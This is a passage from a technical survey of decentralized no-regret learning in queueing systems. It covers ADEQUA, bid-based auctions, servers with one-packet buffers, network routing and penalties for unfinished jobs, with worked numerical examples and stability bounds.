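Outside exploration steps, each queue computes the schedule from its own estimates. If all estimates were exact, the queues would compute the same schedule and never collide. But the queues' estimates differ slightly, and with the textbook constructions a tiny difference can produce an entirely different schedule.

Suppose two queues each have arrival rate 0.6, and two servers have rates 0.9 and 0.7. A simple schedule sends the busier queue to the faster server and the other queue to the slower one. Both servers are faster than 0.6, so the queues stay stable under either assignment. Now suppose queue 1 estimates the two arrival rates as 0.61 and 0.60, while queue 2 estimates them as 0.60 and 0.61. Each queue concludes that it is the busier one, so both go to the faster server in every step. Together they receive 1.2 packets per step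 but clear only 0.9, so estimation errors of 0.01 make the system unstable.

ADEQUA therefore needs a rule under which similar estimates give similar schedules. Among all doubly stochastic matrices, it picks the P that minimizes

maxᵢ [−ln((Pμ)ᵢ − λᵢ)] + ‖P‖²/(2m),

where (Pμ)ᵢ is the number of packets that queue i can clear per step and ‖P‖² is the sum of the squared entries of P. The first term is lowest when the queue with the least spare capacity has as much as possible. The second makes the minimum unique and keeps it from jumping when the estimates change slightly.

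In the example, queue 1 now computes a schedule in which it uses the fast server 52.5 percent of the time, and queue 2 computes one in which queue 1 uses it 47.5 percent of the time. The second half of the problem is to make sure they also agree on when queue 1 uses the fast server.

Two assignments avoid collisions. Assignment A sends queue 1 to the fast server and queue 2 to the slow one, and B does the reverse. Suppose both queues list A first. Queue 1 follows A when the shared random number is below 0.525, queue 2 follows A when it is below 0.475, and each follows B otherwise. They disagree only when the number falls between these values, which happens in 5 percent of steps. Together they clear 0.95 × 1.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 1.57 packets per step, well above the 1.2 that arrive. If queue 2 listed B first, the queues would collide in every step and clear only about 0.8 packets per step.

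The usual method of splitting P into assignments does not control their order. Sentenac and colleagues fix the order by drawing a random cost for each queue-server pair in advance and giving all queues the same costs. At each stage, a queue takes the assignment with the lowest total cost among those still possible, so all queues go through the assignments in order of increasing cost.

### How long the learning takes

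The stability proof uses a margin Δ to measure spare capacity. Δ is the smallest value, over all k, of the gap between the total rate of the k fastest servers and that of the k busiest queues, divided by k. It is 0.2 in the example. Once all estimates are accurate enough, collisions lower a queue's clearing rate by at most 0.1Δ packets per step, and the queue clears at least 0.1Δ more packets per step than it receives. Until then, its backlog grows by at most one packet per step. The backlog at any time is therefore at most the length of the learning period plus a random walk that drifts towards zero.

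All moments of the learning period are finite, so the system is strongly stable at every slack above 1. ADEQUA was the first decentralized learning algorithm with this guarantee.

The bound on the backlog grows like 1/Δ⁵ and contains the factor 2^(5(m² − m + 1)), which is about 33,000 for two servers and 4 × 10¹⁹ for four. The exponential factor comes from how the proof bounds disagreement between queues. The weight of each assignment is what the earlier ones leave over, so an error in one weight carries over to the next, and the bound on the total error doubles each time. For two servers, the resulting bound on how often the queues disagree is 64 times the difference between their matrices, whereas in the example they disagreed exactly as often as their matrices differed. Sentenac and colleagues suspect that the true dependence is milder, but they leave open whether a decomposition with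 a polynomial guarantee exists. They also note that the expected backlog eventually falls to what it would have been under a stable central schedule from the beginning.

Learning can build up a large backlog even with perfect estimates. In the first of the two simulated systems, four queues with arrival rate 0.3125 share one server of rate 1 and three of rate 0.1875, the kind of system in which no-regret learners crowd the fast server. Its slack is 1.25, below both 1.58 and 2. By the rules above, a queue clears about 0.25 packets per step while exploring and 0.39 while following the schedule. Its backlog therefore grows until exploration takes up less than 54 percent of steps, which happens after about 700,000 steps, when roughly 12,000 packets are waiting in each queue.

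For the simulations, Sentenac and colleagues replaced t^(1/5) with t^(1/4) because exploration otherwise took too long. With t^(1/4), the same calculation gives a peak of about 1,000 packets after 47,000 steps. In the simulations, backlogs under ADEQUA rose during the learning phase and then fell, while those of queues running EXP3.P.1 kept growing.

The second system had arrival rates from 0.45 down to 0.15 and servers 2.1 times as fast. Both algorithms were stable there, as the theory predicts, but ADEQUA took longer to settle. With a slack above 2, the simpler selfish algorithm may be the better choice.

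### An auction in place of a shared seed

ADEQUA's exponential bound and its need for a seed both come from having every queue compute the same fixed schedule. Freund, Lykouris and Weng (2022), in *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems*, make the schedule depend on the backlogs instead. Their model also allows a server to be faster for some queues than for others. It changes the server's rule so that each queue attaches a bid to its packet and the server takes the packet with the highest bid. If all queues bid the age of their packets, this is the oldest-first rule.

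Freund and colleagues start from a central policy called MaxWeight. In every step it picks the assignment with the largest sum of backlog times service rate. This keeps the backlogs bounded whenever any policy can, without knowing the arrival rates. But it requires somebody who sees all the backlogs, so they have the queues find the assignment through an auction.

Suppose queue 1 has 100 packets, queue 2 has 20, and the servers have rates 0.9 and 0.6. Multiplying queue length by rate, the servers are worth 90 and 60 to queue 1, and 18 and 12 to queue 2. Both queues start by bidding a small amount for the fast server. Whichever loses raises its bid by a small fraction of the server's value, and they keep outbidding each other until queue 2's bid passes 6. Queue 2 would then gain less than 18 − 6 = 12 from the fast server, while it can gain 12 from the slow server at a price of zero, so it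 switches. Queue 1 keeps the fast server, and the total weight is 90 + 12 = 102, compared with 78 for the other assignment. The queues don't pay these prices, which only determine which queue gets which server.

A queue cannot tell a lost auction from a failed server, so it raises its bid only after a long run of failures. If every server succeeds at least 30 percent of the time, a queue that holds the server fails 20 times in a row with probability below 0.001.

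Time is divided into epochs of equal length. The queues bid during a short first part of each epoch, then stay with the servers they have won for the rest of it. Each new auction uses the current backlogs. A queue that has been stuck with a slow server will have a longer backlog, so it values the fast server more highly and can win it. The queues therefore take turns without a shared source of randomness.

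### Learning the service rates during the auction

The queues do not know the service rates at first, so they do not know what each server is worth to them. Freund and colleagues offer two ways to learn this. In the first, a queue occasionally spends a whole epoch testing a random server, bidding higher than any ordinary bid. Other queues may be testing the same server, so the queue counts results only after its first success, which shows that its bid is the highest.

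In the second method, each queue values a server at the highest rate that is still plausible given its past results, as in upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems. The queue therefore tries servers it knows little about without needing special tests, and this extra preference fades as results come in. The method works only if every server can serve every queue at a positive rate, because otherwise a queue could not distinguish a useless server from one where it is always outbid.

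Mistakes are harder to account for here than in multi-armed bandit problems, because choosing a bad server does more harm when the backlog is long. The proof uses the fact that a backlog changes by at most one packet per step, so a queue with a long backlog now has had one for some time. The harm from one mistake can therefore be spread over many earlier epochs, in which MaxWeight reduced the backlogs by more than enough to offset it.

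The second method also works when queues come and go. Consider two queues with arrival rates 0.7 and 0.4, each with one server that serves it at rate 0.9 and another at 0.3. A new copy replaces queue 2 at the start of every epoch and has to learn from scratch. With forced tests, each newcomer has a 50 percent chance of spending its only epoch at queue 1's good server, so newcomers block that server in about half of all epochs. Queue 1 then clears at most (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 packets per step, and its backlog grows by at least 0.1 per step. With the second method, a newcomer bids little because its backlog is short, so it cannot displace queue 1.

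The guarantee of Freund and colleagues holds for any slack η above 1. When each server is equally fast for all queues, the time average of the expected backlog is at most of order m³/(η − 1)³, ignoring logarithms and for a fixed lower limit on the service rates, plus a term due to learning that vanishes over time. This is weaker than the bounds on all moments for ADEQUA, but it is polynomial in the number of servers. MaxWeight achieves m/(η − 1), and whether any decentralized algorithm can match it is an open question.

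The constants are large here too. In the system with one server of rate 1 and three of rate 0.1875, the formulas behind the theorem give epochs of about 160 million steps.

Freund and colleagues compared their algorithms with ADEQUA in simulations. On that same system, which has little spare capacity, ADEQUA ended with shorter queues because it can eventually match a central scheduler. With eight queues, eight servers, and more spare capacity, the auction learned substantially faster. With 64 queues and four servers, they could not run ADEQUA, because every queue has to solve an optimization problem in every step.

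| | No-regret learners | ADEQUA | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack must exceed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Server takes | Oldest packet | Oldest packet, random if tied | Highest bid |
| Queues need in advance | Nothing about the others | Common clock, number of queues, own number, shared seed | Common clock, limit on the number of queues, lower limits on slack and service rates |
| Proven bound on backlog | Finite, no useful size | Exponential in m² | Polynomial in m |

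Both cooperative algorithms assume that the queues have synchronized clocks. Sentenac and colleagues leave open whether queues that start at different times can reach a slack of 1. Freund and colleagues let queues join late, but a late queue must know when the next epoch begins.

### Would a selfish queue follow the algorithm?

Sentenac and colleagues point out that play under ADEQUA converges to a correlated equilibrium of the patient game. Under that game's cost function, if all queues follow ADEQUA, each has the lowest possible cost of 0, as it does under the central schedule. No queue can therefore gain by deviating at any point, including during the learning phase, so the correlated price of stability remains 1 even when the queues have to learn.

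The same argument applies to any algorithm that keeps all queues stable, including the auction, so its requirements are weak. A queue with 12,000 packets waiting after 700,000 steps still has cost 0 if the backlog eventually comes down. If queues also care about how long their packets wait, nobody has proved that they would follow either algorithm, and small examples suggest they would not.

Under ADEQUA, a queue can exaggerate its arrival rate. Consider again two queues with arrival rate 0.6 and two servers with rates 0.9 and 0.7. If both queues are honest, each gets the fast server half the time, clears 0.8 packets per step when it has packets, and has 0.6 packets waiting on average. During the tests that measure arrival rates, a queue is supposed to stay silent unless a packet has just arrived. Suppose queue 1 sends an old packet during one in eight of those silent steps. The server takes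 the old packet over queue 2's new one, so queue 2 clears fewer packets than it should and estimates queue 1's arrival rate as 0.7.

The rule that favors the queue with the least spare capacity then gives queue 1 the fast server 75 percent of the time. Queue 1's average backlog falls to about 0.36 packets, and queue 2's rises to 1.0. Both queues remain stable, so their growth-rate costs don't change.

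A queue can also cheat in the tests that measure service rates. In the system with one server of rate 1 and three of rate 0.1875, a queue whose turn it is to test a slow server could send its packet to the fast one instead. If its packet is older than its rival's about half the time, its chance of success rises from 0.19 to about 0.5. The rival would then underestimate the fast server's rate. If its estimate fell to 0.5, it would calculate a total capacity of 1.06 packets per step, below the arrival rate of 1.25, and conclude that no schedule can work. ADEQUA then falls back on sending queue 1 to server 1, queue 2 to server 2 and so on, which leaves three queues at servers too slow to keep up with them.

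The oldest-first rule limits this, because a queue that cheats successfully soon has younger packets than its rivals and stops winning. Sentenac and colleagues do not analyze how much a cheater could gain before that happens.

The auction does not deter a queue from monopolizing the fast server, because queues choose their own bids and pay nothing for them. Suppose two queues each have an arrival rate of 0.9, and the servers have rates 1 and 0.82. A queue that always bids far more than its backlog justifies keeps the fast server forever and never has to wait. The other queue must use the slow server, and its backlog grows by 0.08 packets per step. Under the oldest-first rule, by contrast, a queue that insists on the fast server makes both queues fall behind, itself included. Freund and colleagues explicitly assume that queues do not behave selfishly.

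In a 2020 paper cited by Sentenac and colleagues, Boursier and Perchet made cooperative algorithms robust to selfish players in multiplayer bandits, where several players choose among the same slot machines. Collisions in that setting do not carry over to later rounds, however, and a similar result for queues is still missing.

### Algorithms that learn an equilibrium

In some recent work, the algorithm also has to learn an equilibrium. *Stochastic Network Utility Maximization in Strategic Queueing Systems* (Nguyen, Berry and Modiano, 2026) studies networks in which each agent may selfishly maximize its own benefit from the traffic it sends. It uses the generalized Nash equilibrium, in which the choices open to one agent depend on what the others do, for example because they share a link. Under a mild additional assumption, its algorithms achieve a long-run total benefit arbitrarily close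 to that of the best such equilibrium. This guarantee is in the spirit of the price of stability, since the benchmark is the best outcome that selfish agents would sustain.

It does not settle the question for queues that share servers. Palma Foster and Tardos point out that traffic in this model is divisible, so an agent can split it over several routes, whereas a queue must send each packet to one server. They also group the algorithms with ADEQUA as methods that prescribe how agents behave.

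Two other papers from 2026 concern games in which the state changes with the players' actions, as a backlog does. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) aims to learn the best equilibrium. An outcome is an equilibrium if it satisfies one condition for each agent, so while exploring, each agent can check its own condition and broadcast a single bit. This takes much less communication than exchanging backlogs or rates, but more than the queues in ADEQUA or the auction use once they have started. To find the best equilibrium, even a central computer that knows the whole game can in general do little better than search through all the candidates.

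*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers congestion games in which the condition of each resource changes at random over time. The players update simultaneously without communicating, using only the costs they have experienced, and their average distance from a Nash equilibrium shrinks to zero with high probability. But the guarantee allows any Nash equilibrium, including a bad one. Even a full counterpart of this result for queues that share servers would therefore not improve on the price of anarchy, and some systems with a slack of up to 1.58 would remain unstable.

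Palma Foster and Tardos propose further work on learning algorithms that explicitly account for carryover, and ask whether these would converge to equilibria or reach efficient outcomes. When packets compete for servers, no known algorithm is stable at every slack above 1 and also gives queues that care about delay a reason to follow it.

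## Server buffers, networks and waiting costs

In the model so far, a packet that a server fails to process goes straight back to its queue. The switches in data centers have small memories, so a server could keep the packet and try again. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues studied the smallest possible memory, a buffer with room for one packet. One step of their system works as follows:

1. Each queue i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ.
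2. Every queue that holds a packet sends one to a server of its choice.
3. A server with an empty buffer accepts one of the packets that reach it and rejects the others. A server with a full buffer rejects everything.
4. Each server that holds a packet processes it with probability μⱼ. If it fails, it keeps the packet for the next step.

A queue's payoff is now 1 when a server accepts its packet and 0 otherwise, and the queue sees this result immediately. Packets carry no timestamps, and a server may use any rule to choose among packets that arrive together.

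### One queue, several slow servers

With a buffer, a queue can leave a packet at one server and send its next packet to another in the next step. The queue with λ = 1/2 can therefore use two servers of rate 1/3 at once, whereas without buffers it could not clear its packets fast enough with any number of these servers.

One queue cannot get 2/3 of a packet per step through two servers of rate 1/3, even with a scheduler who sees both buffers. If both servers finish in the same step, the queue can refill only one of them in the next step, and the other is idle. Both buffers are empty at the start of one step in seven on average, so the servers together process (1/3) × (2 − 1/7) = 13/21 ≈ 0.619 packets per step. A queue that receives 0.64 packets per step would fall behind, although the total service rate is 2/3.

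The queue does not observe the buffers, and its past results don't show whether a server has room. The server's buffer holds a packet right after every attempt, whether the server accepted or rejected the new packet, so only the time since the last attempt at that server matters. If that was d steps ago, the server has room with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ᵈ. Alternating between the two servers gives d = 2, so with μ = 1/3 the queue clears 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 of a packet per step.

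| How the queue uses two servers of rate 1/3 | Packets cleared per step |
|---|---|
| Always the same server | 0.333 |
| A fair coin flip in each step | 0.500 |
| Alternation | 0.556 |
| A scheduler who sees both buffers | 0.619 |
| Total service rate | 0.667 |

Alternation loses less with slower servers, because they rarely finish at the same time. It clears 5/6 of the total rate here and 23/24 with two servers of rate 1/12.

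Research on buffered servers uses the overprovisioning factor, the total service rate divided by the total arrival rate. It replaces slack, which is no longer the right measure because the k busiest queues can now use more than k servers. No system can be stable if the overprovisioning factor is below 1, but as the example shows, a factor above 1 may not be enough even with a perfect scheduler.

### A first bound of 3

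Abel and colleagues proved that an overprovisioning factor of 3 keeps no-regret learners stable if every arrival rate is below 1/2. Their argument looks at a long window of time and distinguishes two cases:

- Every server holds a packet at least half the time. The servers then clear at least half of their total rate, which is more than arrives.
- Some server is empty more than half the time. It would have accepted a packet in each of those steps, so a queue that always had a packet to send and has no regret must have cleared at least half a packet per step. That is more than it received.

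A factor of 2 would be enough if the first case only required the servers to clear more packets than arrive. But a queue that runs out of packets during the window can build up a small backlog again before the window ends. The proof ignores these backlogs, which can reach about λᵢ² packets per step of the window, and requires extra capacity to compensate. The full condition is that the sum of λᵢ(1 + λᵢ) over the queues is below half the total service rate. The total service rate must therefore exceed about 3 times the total arrival rate when every arrival rate is close to 1/2, and about 2 times when they are all tiny.

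They also showed that a factor below 2 can fail. A queue with λ = 1/2 that picks uniformly among k servers of rate 1/n has no regret and clears k/(n + k − 1) packets per step. It keeps up only if k > n − 1, so the total service rate must be almost 1, twice the arrival rate. In 2026, Palma Foster and Tardos closed the gap between 2 and 3 by finding the exact factor for every limit on the arrival rates.

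### What a learning queue clears on its own

Consider one queue that always has a packet to send, and count steps over a long time T. A packet accepted by server j leaves in the same step with probability μⱼ, and otherwise blocks the server for some further steps. On average it blocks the server for 1/μⱼ − 1 further steps, which we can write as 1/ρⱼ, where

ρⱼ = μⱼ/(1 − μⱼ)

is the odds that the server succeeds. If server j accepts Rⱼ packets, it is blocked for about Rⱼ/ρⱼ steps and open for the remaining T − Rⱼ/ρⱼ.

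Regret is a one-step measure, so it credits server j with one packet for every step in which it was open. If the queue has no regret, the total R that it cleared must be at least this number for every server:

R ≥ T − Rⱼ/ρⱼ, and therefore Rⱼ ≥ ρⱼ(T − R).

Now add this up over the servers and let ρ be the sum of all ρⱼ. The left sides add up to R, so R ≥ ρ(T − R), which gives

R/T ≥ ρ/(1 + ρ).

The right-hand side is the *Hamacher sum* of the service rates, which Horst Hamacher introduced in the 1970s for fuzzy logic. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that every no-regret learner clears at least this many packets per step in the long run. A single learning queue is therefore stable if its arrival rate is below the Hamacher sum.

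For two servers of rate 1/3, each ρⱼ is 1/2, so ρ = 1 and the bound is 1/2. In 1,000 steps, a queue that picks a server by coin flip clears about 500 packets, 250 at each server. Each packet blocks its server for two further steps on average, so each server is blocked for 500 steps and open for the other 500, and the queue has no regret. If the queue had cleared only 400 packets, each server would have been open for 600 steps and the regret would be 200.

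The alternating queue clears 556 packets, while each server is open in only 444 steps. Its regret is about −111, so a learner may do better than the bound. Alternating always gives a server two steps to finish, whereas a coin flip sends the queue back half the time to the server it has just used, which has had only one step. Regret compares the queue with fixed servers, so it does not reward the learner for better timing.

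The coin flip is an example of a general rule that attains the bound exactly. If the queue picks server j with probability ρⱼ/ρ in every step, all servers accept its packets equally often and it has no regret. Any other fixed probabilities leave it with regret. For servers with rates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, and each server accepts about 61 percent of the packets sent to it.

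### How much better the best policy is

The benchmark is a policy that knows all the service rates but, like the learner, sees only what happens to its own packets. Palma Foster and Tardos show that it clears at most

1 − (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) … (1 − μₘ)

packets per step. For a given number of attempts at a server, it is best to space them evenly, because each extra step of waiting adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The best division of attempts among the servers then makes every attempt equally likely to succeed, and this leads to the product. When all m servers have the same rate, visiting them in rotation reaches the bound.

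The bound is at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a no-regret learner clears at least a fraction

(ρ/(1 + ρ)) / (1 − e^(−ρ))

of what the best policy does. This fraction is lowest at ρ ≈ 1.79, where it is 0.642/0.834 ≈ 0.77. Palma Foster and Tardos call the inverse, about 1.3, the *price of learning*. Many identical servers with total odds of 1.79 come arbitrarily close to this worst case if the queue chooses among them at random. In the example with two servers, the fraction is 0.5/0.556 = 0.9.

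Their simulations suggest that the lower bound predicts a standard algorithm's performance well. They ran EXP3 for a hundred million steps on the servers with rates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It cleared 0.6062 packets per step, compared with the bound of 0.60625 and at most 0.685 for the best policy. Its average probabilities ended very close to 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. A test with seven servers also gave probabilities similar to those in the theory.

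In another set of runs, packets arrived at rates 0.005 to 0.015 below the bound. The backlog first rose sharply, then declined to a steady level. The closer the arrival rate was to the bound, the higher the peak and the longer the decline. All these arrival rates were above 0.5, the rate of the fastest server, so without buffers the queue would have been unstable no matter how it chose servers.

### Several learning queues

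With several queues, let λ_max be an upper limit on the individual arrival rates. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that the system is stable if every queue is a no-regret learner, with high probability in every long window, and

λ₁ + … + λₙ < (1 − λ_max)(μ₁ + … + μₘ).

The tight overprovisioning factor is therefore 1/(1 − λ_max), which is 2 when arrival rates are at most 1/2 and about 1.11 when they are at most 0.1.

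A queue that is falling behind clears fewer than λ_max packets per step. If it has no regret, no server was open for more than a fraction λ_max of the time, since always sending to that server would have cleared more. So every server was busy for at least a fraction 1 − λ_max of the time, and together they cleared at least (1 − λ_max) times their total service rate. If this exceeds the total arrival rate, the total backlog shrinks.

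This is not yet a proof, because the longest queue may grow in one window while the total shrinks, and the reverse may happen in the next. The proof has to rule out that the two take turns forever. It uses the potential

Φ = N + μM,

where N is the total number of waiting packets, M is the length of the longest queue and μ is the total service rate. Let λ be the total arrival rate and b the fraction of a window during which the least busy server holds a packet. Then, ignoring small errors:

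- N changes by at most λ − bμ per step, because every server is busy for at least a fraction b of the time.
- M changes by at most λ_max − (1 − b) per step, because the least busy server was open for a fraction 1 − b of the time and the longest queue has no regret.

A busier system clears more packets in total but gives the longest queue fewer chances to be served. Weighting M by μ makes these two effects of b cancel, so Φ changes by at most λ − (1 − λ_max)μ per step for any value of b.

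Four queues with arrival rate 0.25 each and seven servers with service rate 0.2 each satisfy the condition, since the total arrival rate is 1, the total service rate is 1.4 and (1 − 0.25) × 1.4 = 1.05.

| Time the least busy server holds a packet | Largest change in N per step | Largest change in M per step | Largest change in N + 1.4M per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
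| 75 percent | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 90 percent | −0.26 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The bound on M requires the longest queue to have packets throughout the window, which holds once M is at least three times the window length. The potential then falls on average whenever it is large, so Pemantle and Rosenthal's theorem, also used in the bufferless proof, shows that the expected backlog stays bounded.

### What the factor measures

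An example with a single queue shows that the factor 1/(1 − λ_max) is tight. The queue has arrival rate λ and m equal servers whose odds add up to λ/(1 − λ). If it picks servers uniformly at random, it has no regret and clears exactly λ packets per step, so its expected backlog grows without bound. As m grows, the total service rate approaches λ/(1 − λ), which is 1/(1 − λ) times the arrival rate. Because this example has no competing packets, no rule for choosing among packets could lower the factor.

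Some of this extra capacity is needed because the queues cannot see the buffers, and the rest because they have to learn. With many slow servers, a scheduler that sees the buffers can nearly always find an empty buffer, so it needs a total service rate only just above λ. A queue that visits the servers in rotation without seeing the buffers needs a total service rate of about −ln(1 − λ).

| Arrival rate λ | Factor needed if buffers are visible | Factor needed by rotation | Factor needed by the worst no-regret learner |
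|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.56 | 10 |

The factor of 10 in the last row applies to a queue that must succeed in nine steps out of ten while choosing servers at random. For busy queues, a rotation or a way to check whether servers have room would save a lot of capacity. Palma Foster and Tardos leave open how much capacity learners need if they can check for room, or if the buffers are larger.

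They also leave open what happens if the queues are patient. So the buffered model has an exact factor for learners, but no counterpart yet to the price of anarchy of 1.58.

Typical systems may need less capacity than the theorem requires. Abel and colleagues simulated three equally busy queues running EXP3 on servers with rates 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Backlogs grew in proportion to time only when arrivals exceeded about 90 percent of the total service rate. Palma Foster and Tardos's condition guarantees stability for this system with arrivals up to 71 percent of that rate.

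### Why buffers stop queues from crowding

Without buffers, low arrival rates do not reduce the slack needed for stability. In Gaitonde and Tardos's example where all queues crowd the fast server, arrival rates go to zero as the number of queues grows, yet a slack approaching 2 still fails to ensure stability. With buffers, the slack needed goes to 1 as arrival rates go to zero.

The version with ten queues has a total arrival rate of 1.1 and a total service rate of 1.81. With buffers, the condition is 1.1 < 0.89 × 1.81 ≈ 1.61, so no-regret learners are stable. (The theorem assumes rates below 1, but lowering the fast server's rate to 0.999 hardly changes the numbers.)

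With buffers, crowding causes regret because a slow server that nobody uses has an empty buffer in every step. In hindsight, each queue could have placed one packet there per step instead of clearing 0.1 at the fast server, so its regret is 0.9 per step. This estimate is far too optimistic, since a queue that moved to the slow server for good would find the buffer full most of the time and clear only 0.09 packets per step. The one-step measure ignores the later effects of a choice whether or not servers have buffers. Without buffers, the queues stay where they are, but with buffers this error makes idle servers look better than they are, so the queues spread out.

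The queues therefore do not need timestamps. The system with one busy queue and a thousand quiet ones was unstable under random service without buffers. Its total arrival rate is 1.1, its total service rate is 6, and no queue has an arrival rate above 0.2. With buffers, it is stable however the servers choose among packets, because 1.1 is below 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

### Queues that can reach only some servers

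Both models let every queue use every server. Fu and colleagues return to servers without buffers and drop this assumption. Their condition for central scheduling is the same as before, (Pμ)ᵢ > λᵢ for every queue i, except that the matrix P of time shares may use only existing connections, and each of its rows and columns may sum to less than 1.

By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, this is equivalent to a condition on weights. Give each queue i any weight αᵢ ≥ 0, not all of them zero. Then some assignment of queues to different servers must clear more weight per step than arrives:

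Σ αᵢ μ_s(i) > Σ αᵢ λᵢ,

where s(i) is the server assigned to queue i and the left-hand sum covers the queues that get one. It is clear why this is necessary. If no assignment clears more weight than arrives, then the weighted backlog does not shrink on average under any schedule. The lemma adds that nothing else can go wrong.

If every queue can reach every server, it is enough to check weights of 0 and 1. Giving weight 1 to the k busiest queues and 0 to the others yields the slack condition. If some connections are missing, other weights matter. An example adapted from Fu and colleagues has two queues and two servers, with service rates 0.51 and 0.26. Queue 1 has arrival rate 0.25 and can use both servers. Queue 2 has arrival rate 0.125 and can use only the faster one.

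| Weights of queue 1 and queue 2 | Most weight cleared per step | Weight arriving per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2.04 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.51 | 0.125 | 4.08 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.77 | 0.375 | 2.05 |
| 1 and 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.311 | 1.64 |

A central scheduler can keep up with arrivals only until they rise by a factor of 1.64, because both queues need the fast server.

Fu and colleagues prove that no-regret learners are stable if the ratio is above 2 for every choice of weights from 0 and 1. The learners in the example are therefore stable, although a scheduler could not handle twice the traffic. So doubling the capacity is always enough for stability, as in the original model, and may be more than necessary when connections are missing.

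As in the fully connected case, if queue i can use server j, the old packets cleared by queue i and those cleared by server j add up to at least the number of steps in which server j would succeed, apart from regret. The proof matches queues that still hold old packets with different servers and sums this bound over the pairs. Each cleared packet counts at most twice, which gives the factor of 2. At the end of a window a queue either holds old packets or does not, so the only weights are 1 and 0.

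For fully connected systems of n queues, slack above 2 − 1/n is enough, but they show that a weaker condition also suffices. For each k, the combined rate of the k fastest servers must be more than 2 − 1/k times that of the k busiest queues. The fastest server therefore only has to be faster than the busiest queue, and the two fastest need more than 1.5 times the combined rate of the two busiest.

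### Packets that pass through several servers

In a larger network, a packet may have to pass through several servers, each of which has its own queue and sends packets on to the next. If queues still get a payoff of 1 whenever the next server processes their packet, no finite capacity factor guarantees stability.

Suppose a source receives 0.3 packets per step and can send them to server A or server B. Server A succeeds with probability 0.9, but the only server behind it succeeds with probability 0.01. Server B succeeds with probability 0.8, and the server behind it with probability 0.9. A source that learns from its own packets prefers A, so 0.29 packets per step pile up at the server behind A, although the route through B could carry all of them. Even with ten times the capacity, the server behind A would process only 0.1 packets per step, and for any larger factor, packets would still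 pile up if its success probability were low enough. Fu and colleagues give an example of this kind with two sources.

Their remedy uses the lengths of neighboring queues. If a queue with Qᵢ packets sends one to a server with Qⱼ packets waiting, and the server processes it, the payoff is Qᵢ − Qⱼ. Servers choose the packet from the longest queue instead of the oldest packet. In the example, the payoff from sending to A falls as its backlog grows, until the source sends to B instead.

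The payoff fits the stability proof because it measures how much a move reduces backlogs. The potential is now ½ Σ Qᵢ(Qᵢ − 1), and moving one packet from queue i to server j lowers it by Qᵢ − Qⱼ − 1, one less than the payoff. No-regret learners with these payoffs therefore reduce the potential almost as fast as they can. With this change, a network is stable whenever a central scheduler could handle twice the arrivals. Fu and colleagues extend the result to arrivals chosen by an adversary within fixed limits, and to networks where a packet's type determines which servers can process it.

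The new payoff requires queues to know their neighbors' backlogs and take them into account. A router that only wants to clear its own packets still has the original payoff, so it has no reason to hold back from a congested server for its neighbors' sake. An operator could program the new payoff into the routers' learning algorithms, but the queues would then be less selfish than in the original model.

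### A penalty for unfinished jobs

*Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems*, by Baudin, Scarsini and Venel, also changes payoffs, but by penalizing players for the work they leave behind. In this game of timing, all players share one server, which processes one job in each of the L slots of a period. Each of the I players (3 ≤ I ≤ L) receives one new job per period and picks a slot in which all her jobs join the queue.

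A player incurs a cost of 1 per job for every slot between joining and the end of the period, so she would like to join late. Each job the server has not finished by the end adds a penalty C and returns in the next period, along with her new job. Players are myopic and consider only the current period's costs.

If the penalty is below 1, everyone waits until the last slot. The server then processes one job per period while each of the I players adds one, so with five players the backlog grows by four jobs per period, no matter how long the period is.

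A large penalty prevents this. If C is above (L + I)²L, the system is stable when the players follow any myopic coarse correlated equilibrium, which includes every Nash equilibrium of the single-period game. For ten slots and five players, the threshold is 15² × 10 = 2,250, compared with a waiting cost of at most 10 per job. The proof shows that the number of jobs k never exceeds L + I, which is 15 here:

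- If k is at most L, the next period starts with at most L old jobs and I new ones.
- If k is above L, the penalty exceeds k²L. Everyone then joins in the first slot, since this is the unique coarse correlated equilibrium mentioned earlier. The server works throughout the period and finishes L jobs, and at most L new ones arrive, so k does not grow.

The bad equilibria disappear even if I = L, when there is no spare capacity. This is possible because arrivals and service are deterministic, and it would not hold with random arrivals or failures. The penalty does not make the equilibria efficient, however. Even when all jobs fit into the period and C is above k², every Nash equilibrium leaves some job late with positive probability. Each player could avoid the risk of being late by joining early enough, but some risk a later slot to save waiting time.

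Players who learn need a different penalty. The paper gives each player a separate copy of exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, for each number of jobs she might hold. If I is below L and the penalty is above 4kL, the number of jobs stays bounded with probability 1. With ten slots, this threshold is 600 when there are 15 jobs in the system and 4,000 when there are 100. Baudin, Scarsini and Venel conjecture that no constant penalty would be enough for learners.

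## What learners reach in other server-sharing games

For queues, the price of anarchy differs from the capacity that learners need, because unserved packets carry over from one step to the next. In many other models of shared servers, each round starts afresh, and a bound on the worst equilibrium often applies to learners too. The best equilibrium in these games can still fall short of the optimum, and it can be much harder to find.

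### Load balancing on parallel machines

The price of anarchy began with a model of this kind in *Worst-case Equilibria*, where several agents each have one job and choose one of m machines. An agent's cost is the load of its machine, which is the total length of the jobs on it. The system's cost is the load of the fullest machine, averaged over the agents' random choices.

If two agents each use a fair coin flip to place a job of length 1 on one of two equal machines, neither can gain by changing its odds, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The jobs land on the same machine half the time, so the fuller machine has an average load of 1.5. The best assignment puts one job on each machine, for a load of 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that the ratio of equilibrium load to best load on two equal machines never exceeds 3/2, whatever the number and lengths of the jobs, so the price of anarchy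 is exactly 3/2.

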